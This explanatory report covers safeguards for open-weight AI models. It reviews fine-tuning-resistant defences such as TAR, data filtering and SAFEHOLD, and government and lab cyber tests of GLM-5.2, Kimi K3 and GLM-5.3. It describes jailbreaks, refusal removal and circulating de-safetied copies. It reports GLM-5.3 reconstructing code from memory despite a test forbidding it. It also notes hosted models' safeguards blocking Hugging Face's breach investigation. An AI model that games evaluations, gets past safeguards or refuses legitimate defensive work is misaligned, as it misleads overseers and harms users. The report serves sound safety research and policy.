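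Safeguards have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and developers have to take into account how they will release the model. They must also test the safeguards under the same kinds of pressure, and must test more the more they rely on those safeguards to judge the risk acceptable. A developer that argues its model is harmless even without refusals would need less testing of the refusals but stronger evidence about the model's abilities.

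For tests of ability, the code lists fine-tuning as a possible technique and requires evaluators to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". This naturally reads as requiring a developer to train an open-weight model towards harm when the relevant attackers can fine-tune the weights, though the code doesn't say so explicitly. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out the model's full ability or attackers deactivate its safeguards.

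The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days was for carrying out reviewers' recommendations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give a sense of how tight OpenAI's schedule was.

Under the code, the European Commission expects a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks turn out to be unacceptable, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the assessment before release, or from initially withholding the weights, which is another measure the code lists.

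U.S. guidance is similar but worded less strongly. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, which invited comments on it until March 2025. The draft covers models that show a high level of dangerous ability or "could be easily modified to exhibit" it, so a developer can't exclude a model just because the released version refuses or performs poorly.

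The draft recommends that evaluators get the best performance they can from a model by adjusting prompts and software, fine-tuning the model, or using other methods. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for the difference when they interpret the results. The draft also suggests testing the model without safeguards and considering what attackers could do with direct access to its parameters. A developer might leave a margin of safety because people will learn to "misuse or augment the model after it is deployed".

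The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers offer a model through a hosted interface to learn about its effects before releasing its weights. It also warns that developers have few ways to undo a public release.

Both documents support the main steps of worst-case testing, including fine-tuning the model and allowing for what the tests missed. Neither sets a training budget, a number of attempts or a score at which a developer should withhold the weights. Two companies could therefore follow the same guidance, one fine-tuning for a weekend and the other for months, and reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

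## Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop other people from training them, but can try to make harmful training slow, expensive or ineffective. Some researchers have trained models against simulated attacks, and others have left dangerous material out of pre-training so that an attacker has nothing to recover. A company that runs a fine-tuning service controls the training, so it can also build protection into that process.

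### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first scrambles the model's internal activity on a dangerous subject so that the model answers questions about it badly. Ordinary fine-tuning can quickly undo this change, so a second stage is meant to make it last.

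The second stage is a loop. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, and checks how well the copy now handles the dangerous subject. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less next time, and also trains it on harmless text to preserve its other abilities. The quantity to minimise has one part for each aim:

L(θ) = λ₁ · E[L_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

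Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. E is an average over different attacks. L_resist is low when the attacked copy does badly on the dangerous subject, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The second part is

L_retain(θ) = E[L_text(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

where x is a harmless text and L_text is the usual loss for predicting its tokens. The last term penalises any change in the model's internal activity, h, from what it was before the loop began.

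TAR approximates how a change to the original weights would affect the model after a full simulated attack, because calculating this exactly may not be feasible. It finds the change that would most reduce L_resist for the attacked copy and applies that change to the original.

The choice of L_resist turned out to matter a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss shoot up for the first few steps (updates of the weights), after which the attacker recovered. It worked better to maximise the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are:

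H = −Σ p log p

With four possible tokens, entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. Trained this way, the model eventually resisted each simulated attack from start to finish.

The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but are not hazardous themselves. Random guessing scores 25%. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, and the test attacks usually lasted 500.

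| Subject | Undefended model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Loss of other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

TAR's average cybersecurity score of 28.6% after the attacks was a large improvement, since none of the earlier defences in the comparison kept it below 41%. But an average is a weak measure of security, because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. The average over the 24 attacks would still be 28.6% if one had restored the full 46.4% and the other 23 had left the model at about 28%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied with the type of fine-tuning.

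TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which are a code model's main safeguard. Five fine-tuning attacks had an average success rate of 63.9% against TAR and 72.5% against ordinary safety training. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What outside tests of TAR found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the biosecurity tests five times each, using the TAR developers' own code. In the original paper, the attack failed completely in two of these tests and partly succeeded in the third. Those results fell within the range of the new ones, so they weren't mistaken. But in all three tests, the most successful of the five attacks raised the score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

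A single run can easily mislead. An attack that works 40% of the time fails in 60% of single runs, but all five runs in a set fail only 8% of the time. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with a second defence, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. In two of the settings they repeated, the worst of five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

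The original tests had also missed some problems. Even before anyone fine-tuned it, an early version of the TAR biology model scored above 45% on questions in its normal chat format, though it scored at chance on the same questions in the standard format. The developers released a version that fixed this, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

The corrected version scored 21.1% on HumanEval, the test of short programs, down from 54.7% for the original Llama model. On school maths problems, the score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. A general knowledge test fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so anyone relying on that test would have missed most of the loss. The model also complied more often with harmful requests outside biology, with one measure rising from 4.3% to 18.8%. A developer of a code model could hardly accept losing more than half of its HumanEval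 score, even for a safeguard that worked.

Hossain and colleagues tested a public TAR model in TamperBench. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's, but it scored only about 18% on knowledge and reasoning, compared with Llama's 45%. The drop came mostly from wrong answers. They also applied TAR to three models themselves, and it reduced the average harm score after malicious attacks in only one, from 0.85 to 0.79.

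According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The version that Tamirisa and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025 claims "hundreds of steps". Hossain and colleagues cite a broader comparison by Casper and colleagues, who observed that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers support only several hundred. Resistance to fine-tuning also may not carry over to other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remained brittle under tampering that required fewer resources and no training.

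Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence is meant to withstand. They compare this to the certification of safes, where one rating means only that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A limited defence can still be useful. For example, it might keep a company's ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally weakening refusals, even if it can't stop someone from deliberately removing them.

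### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR is meant to block access to harmful knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent models from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons.

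Their filter has two stages, so that the slower check runs on only a small share of the documents. A program first searches each document for terms from a list and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. That clears more than 90% of the text. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then screens the rest for documents to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

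The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on roughly 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the defences added after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid another defence that scrambles a model's internal activity.

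On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed items that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. The TAR results used the original questions, so a score of 45% there need not reflect any knowledge of biology, whereas a score above 60% is much harder to explain by such shortcuts.

A clear weakness of filtering is that models can still use information they are given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding the activity-scrambling defence made the models much worse at using such text, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried. The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make their ignorance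 more durable, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

It is unclear how much protection resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning provides. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. This obstacle is probably smaller in software security, because researchers routinely publish detailed analyses of flaws once a fix is available.

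Defeating a safeguard never has to take more computing power than training a comparable model without it, so Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who have that much. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used less than a thousandth as many tokens as pre-training, far below that limit. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the team that built the models, and outside tests have tended to produce lower figures than developers report. There is reason to expect this one to hold up better, because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject but only has to restore what a TAR model already learned.

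### Whether filtering could work for code

Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It isn't reliable even in biology, where they note that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction. They think filtering can suppress precise knowledge a model gets from a small share of its documents, but not tendencies it can pick up almost anywhere. They examined another group's models, trained on data filtered for harmful content in general, and found them not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning.

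Some offensive security skill is precise knowledge, such as how to get around a particular browser protection, and much of that may come from a limited number of technical articles. But much of the rest comes from the same ordinary code, bug reports and tests that teach a model to fix bugs.

Filtering errors would also remove harmless code and let some attack material through. Suppose 1% of the documents in a collection of code mainly teach attacks, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would discard 5.85% of the collection, and about 85% of the discarded documents would be harmless. These would probably include many security fixes and their tests, which use the same vocabulary as attacks. If the documents were of similar length and the collection held a trillion tokens, about a billion tokens of attack material would remain. Casper and colleagues say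 it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use information supplied to it as text, and this weakness is also more serious for code. A coding agent reads files, documentation and error messages that may contain what the filter kept out of its training. When GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, the fixes showed where the flaws were, and a filtered model would have had the same information.

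Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits through post-training, without changing the base model. A developer who filtered exploits out of the pre-training data and then rewarded the model for finding vulnerabilities would restore some of that ability. Many teams build their code models on another developer's general model, so they can't filter the pre-training data.

TAR's cybersecurity result is slightly encouraging. The model's security score fell to the level of guessing while its other knowledge fell by 7.5 points, so security knowledge is at least partly separable from the rest. But the test used multiple-choice questions about security, and the measure of lost knowledge didn't include programming. Researchers would need to train matching code models with and without attack material, then compare them on ordinary debugging and exploit writing, before and after fine-tuning,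 to find out whether filtering works for code. Until then, the biology results are only weak evidence that filtering would protect a code model. A narrow filter might still keep some ready-made techniques from novices.

### Protection inside a fine-tuning service

Tian and colleagues designed a defence called SAFEHOLD for companies that host fine-tuning. The company keeps eight harmful requests and a standard refusal of its own, and adds two terms to the loss at every update:

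L = L_customer + λ_a · L_anchor + λ_r · L_refusal

L_customer is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples. L_anchor compares the fine-tuned model with the original at the first token of its answers to the eight requests. If p(v) is the probability that the fine-tuned model now gives to token v, and q(v) is the original model's, the penalty for each request is

D = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

Suppose the original model had two possible openings and chose the refusal 90% of the time. The penalty is zero if that probability stays at 90%, 0.51 if it falls to 50%, and 1.99 if it falls to 5%. L_refusal then trains the model on every token of the standard refusal, because Tian and colleagues had found that an answer can begin with a refusal and then comply with the request.

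They fine-tuned their five models on the same 300 harmful examples with the defence in place. The table gives each model's average attack success rate across their three collections of malicious-code requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without SAFEHOLD | Fine-tuned with SAFEHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.5% | 95.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% | 94.8% | 16.4% |
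| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 92.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 54.0% | 97.3% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.2% | 95.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 52.0% | 95.1% | 23.1% |

The average is 72 percentage points lower with SAFEHOLD than without it, and lower than before the harmful fine-tuning. The best of five other defences averaged 47.4%. The models also refused 2.7% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 59% after fine-tuning without a defence.

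Both added terms were necessary. The average attack success rate was 71.9% with only the anchor and 43.3% with only the complete refusal. Combining the anchor with only the refusal's first token gave 61.7%, which supports the view that protecting the start of an answer isn't enough.

SAFEHOLD raised the average HumanEval score from 38.2% with undefended fine-tuning to 48.4%. This is also above the 42.0% that the models scored before any fine-tuning, which is odd because neither the harmful examples nor the refusals were meant to teach programming. Some of the gain may come from changes in how the models format their answers. HumanEval measures whether a model kept its general coding ability, but a customer would also want to know whether it learned what their own data was meant to teach.

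The defence is sensitive to the weight on its refusal term. Both halving and doubling that weight raised the average attack success rate for all five models. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the rate rose from 34.8% to 69.7% with half the weight and 59.2% with double. If Tian and colleagues chose the weight by looking at these same test requests, the headline result somewhat overstates the protection, and a provider with a different model might get less. All these figures come from the defence's developers, as TAR's first results did, and the largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters.

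Even if outside tests confirm the results, SAFEHOLD can't protect downloaded weights, because anyone who fine-tunes a copy can leave out the two extra terms and train on L_customer alone. Tian and colleagues don't claim that it can, and their threat model assumes that the provider runs the training. Hossain and colleagues distinguish defences that depend on someone controlling the fine-tuning from those that a developer builds into a model before release. Only the second kind, which includes TAR, can help once the weights are public.

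## How government institutes and laboratories tested released models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, retry a task as often as they like, connect it to their own tools, remove its refusals and train it to be more skilled. In the second half of 2026, government institutes and companies tested three leading open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), mostly as the developers had released them. Those tests covered only part of what such a user could do.

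### GLM-5.2 refused requests but not tasks

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after Z.ai released the weights. It ran the downloaded model on its own servers, so any filters on Z.ai's hosted service couldn't affect the results.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, on subjects such as planning, sabotage and evading common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals, and reported the results for the most effective one. With that jailbreak, the model still refused most requests, and its answers tended to contain less relevant detail than without it.

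By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, none of which mentioned a malicious purpose. The model could take up to 300 turns on each task.

CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed. It calls its results "a lower bound" because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. This limit matters most for the 30 malicious requests, where a modified copy would presumably comply far more often. The exploit tasks had no refusals to remove, so refusals probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 21.4%. The model lacked skill, and a user who wanted a more capable version would have had to train it further, which CAISI didn't test either.

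The comparison with closed models also needs care because CAISI measured the U.S. models' ability with system-level safeguards off and their refusals with those safeguards on. The closed models' ability scores therefore come from versions that the public can't use, while GLM-5.2's score comes from a model that anyone can download.

### Kimi K3 completed one simulated attack in ten

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the planned deadline for releasing its weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks.

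On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report had listed GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points between publications means little. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best U.S. models reached step 28.5.

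Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is more worrying than its average result. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten gives only a very rough estimate of the success rate, but a criminal who can choose among many weakly protected companies doesn't need a high one. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a path deliberately built in for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

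### Two weeks between launch and release

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying a release of weights.

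According to the same article, Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The delay could still have helped by giving defenders time to use the model first. Z.ai said on launch day that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. But two weeks is a short time to fix a flaw and get users to install the update. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits.

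### Anthropic's test with refusals removed

On September 29 Anthropic published a report by Fasano and colleagues, who tested the released GLM-5.3 and a version with its refusals removed. According to Vonk's summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), the released model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered version refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions.

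Anthropic also tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in a simulated scenario, with 50 trials of each. The model complied in 64% of trials with one method and 92% with another. With the third, which used altered weights, it complied in all 50 trials, a result still compatible with a true rate as low as 94%.

Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks didn't succeed against Claude, Anthropic's own model. But Vonk points out that two of the three attacks need access that users of the hosted Claude models don't have. The comparison therefore reflects how each company distributes its model as much as how well it trained the model to refuse.

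Removing the refusals may add little for exploit writing. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model refused none. It completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Like GLM-5.2, it seems to refuse mostly requests that sound malicious, so a copy without refusals would mainly help someone who can't or won't phrase a request as ordinary security work.

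### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

In its most quoted result, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April and made available only to selected organisations because it judged a public release too dangerous. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview.

A gap of six could easily be luck. If the two models had the same chance of success, the best estimate of that chance would be 106 successes in 820 attempts, or p = 0.129. The standard deviation of the gap between their totals would then be

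√(2 × 410 × p × (1 − p)) = √(2 × 410 × 0.129 × 0.871) ≈ 9.6

Two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time.

The models may still differ in ability. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to about 6 in Mythos Preview's. If the true difference were 6 points, Mythos Preview would build roughly three exploits for every two from GLM-5.3. The calculation also treats all 410 attempts as independent, but they were presumably ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. A model that succeeds once on a flaw may succeed on most of its attempts at it, so the gap between the models could be quite different on another set of flaws.

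Anthropic's other benchmark had 100 tasks, based on open-source projects, that required a model to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

Four successes are weak evidence for a threshold. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally able and had one try each at every task, each success would be equally likely to come from either model, so the chance that all four came from GLM-5.3 would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. The Japanese institute's result is more convincing. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight tasks and GLM-5.2 on none, and the same calculation puts the chance of that at (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%.

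An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This is a single case without a success rate, but the objection that a model may have seen ExploitBench's known flaws in training does not apply here, because these flaws were unknown.

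Irregular's tests show that the objection is serious. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model reconstructed code from memory, which contributed to the result. It did this even in a separate test that explicitly forbade doing so. Such recall inflates a measure of how well a model finds new flaws. It matters less for estimating harm, since many real attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't yet fixed.

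### Why CAISI's figures look so different

CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. Vonk reports that CAISI called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but judged it clearly weaker than the best U.S. models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with a best U.S. score of 100%. The gap is much larger in CAISI's figures than in Anthropic's, where the models are nearly level.

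Four organisations have published ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's comparison of the model with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model newer than Mythos Preview. 日本時事新聞 reports the Japanese institute's figures.

| Tester | Scoring | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits only, every attempt counted | 12.2% | Mythos Preview, 13.7% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Partial credit, one try | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 32.6% |
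| Z.ai | Partial credit | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three tries | 61.1% | Best U.S. score, 100% |

Partial credit explains most of the gap between GLM-5.3's 12% score and its other scores. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 averaged more than half of the available points but ran code of its choice on only seven of the 41 flaws, or 17%. Partial credit can also understate differences in how often models reach the highest level. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63% as many points as GLM-5.3 but reached the highest level on one flaw, compared with eight for GLM-5.3.

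Taking the best of three tries raises scores further. If a model builds a complete exploit in 12.2% of attempts, and every flaw is equally hard, the chance of at least one success in three tries is

1 − (1 − 0.122)³ ≈ 32%

GLM-5.3 trails so far behind in CAISI's results mostly because of the model it was compared with, not because of the scoring. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench in July, so the perfect score almost certainly belongs to a later model. The 57.2% seems to be an average over multiple attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's 61.1%, but the two figures give no reason to think Mythos Preview was far ahead.

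CAISI estimated that, overall, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best U.S. models on a combined measure of security skill. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic and CAISI therefore broadly agree that GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed model of the spring, and that the best closed models had since improved. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, based on Epoch AI's index, which uses different tests.

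In CAISI's ExploitGym tests, the highest-scoring U.S. model reached 44.4%, compared with 9.4% for GLM-5.3. Extra time seems to help Mythos 5 more than GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai raised the time limit from two hours to six, GLM-5.3's total rose from 105 tasks to 130, and Mythos 5's rose from 181 to 247.

The comparison with Mythos Preview is more useful for judging what attackers can now do, while defenders with access to the latest models can use the comparison with those models to estimate their lead. Both comparisons depend on the test date. On October 2 the Japanese institute reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about a month. By October 30 it had tested GLM-5.3 and published a very different result. It also warned that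 failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that an open-weight model lacks it, since attackers can freely change the information and tools they give the model.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to its models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, thinks this request may be both sincere and commercially convenient.

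The measurements are fairly reliable, because CAISI, the Japanese institute and Irregular all found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open-weight model. CAISI had warned in July, before GLM-5.3 existed, that people who run open-weight models themselves can bypass the safeguards.

Fasano and colleagues' statement that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" is easier to dispute, because the released model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. According to Vonk, they also don't mention the two-week delay. Their description is fair if "meaningful" safeguards are those that can withstand someone who has the weights, but hardly any open-weight model meets that standard.

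### Modified copies in circulation

Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so people who wanted a copy without refusals didn't need to know how to make one. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a U.S. start-up launched a commercial version without many of the usual safeguards on August 31. The company advertises that its models will do what others refuse to do.

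Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed. One model drew attention because its publisher had marketed it for cyberattacks, and Hugging Face took it down, but many others remained in November. Stokel-Walker questions how the platform applies its content policy to such models. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called them "certainly problematic".

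The figure of 6,500 shows that modified models are easy to find, but it's a poor measure of danger. Publishers choose the tags themselves, so the count misses models that aren't tagged as modified. It may also include several copies of the same model, and many models too weak to help with an attack. It doesn't measure how many people use the models or for what, and some uses are legitimate, such as security research that a standard model refuses to help with. Taking a model down makes it harder to find but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

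### How much harm the release added

On October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had, by every measure, crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. In his view, if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

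The argument is strongest against the most extreme forecasts. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Such a disaster would probably have been visible by October, but a moderate rise in successful break-ins might not have been, because victims often learn of an intrusion late or keep it quiet, and investigators can rarely tell which model helped the attacker. Five or six weeks is also little time for criminals to build a new tool into their work.

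Lambert (2026) reconsidered the earlier argument on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks. Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also notes that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since someone with a working browser exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

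October's events are inconclusive. A surge in disclosed vulnerabilities may mean that defenders are using AI well, since people often report vulnerabilities so that others can fix them. To link the reported hacks to open-weight models, investigators would need evidence of which models the attackers used.

Much of the disagreement comes down to what people compare the release with. The marginal risk of a release is

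expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes what attackers could already do with their own skills, older open models, and hosted models whose safeguards they can get past. It also includes what they would soon have been able to do anyway. If another developer would have released an equally capable model three months later, this release brought the harm forward by three months, which is close to what Lambert describes as an acceleration rather than a step change.

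How much GLM-5.3 added to attackers' abilities depends on the baseline. It added a lot compared with earlier open models, since neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench flaw. It added little skill compared with Mythos Preview, but most attackers never had access to that model, so its abilities don't belong in their baseline. A near-tie between an open model and a restricted one is therefore evidence of a larger marginal risk than a near-tie between two open models.

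Exploit tests also leave out some of what an attacker gains. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but private AI agents could help with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to staying in it. Attackers who run a model on their own hardware also don't have to worry about a provider watching their requests or closing their account. If Saxe is right, GLM-5.2 carried a substantial marginal risk even though it scored zero on the hardest exploits.

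Released models also help defenders, so a full account of the harm they cause has to subtract the harm they prevent. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach because the safeguards on leading U.S. models had blocked the work. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. Nobody has published a measurement that compares the harm caused with the harm prevented, so any claim about which is larger is a judgement.

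An article in Lawfare argues that governments should put less effort into requiring guardrails and more into securing their own and companies' systems, because keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The article is probably right that this can't be done for years, but a delay can still be valuable. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave trusted defenders less than five months before the weights of a roughly comparable model became public. The defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though users are protected only after they install a fix for each one.
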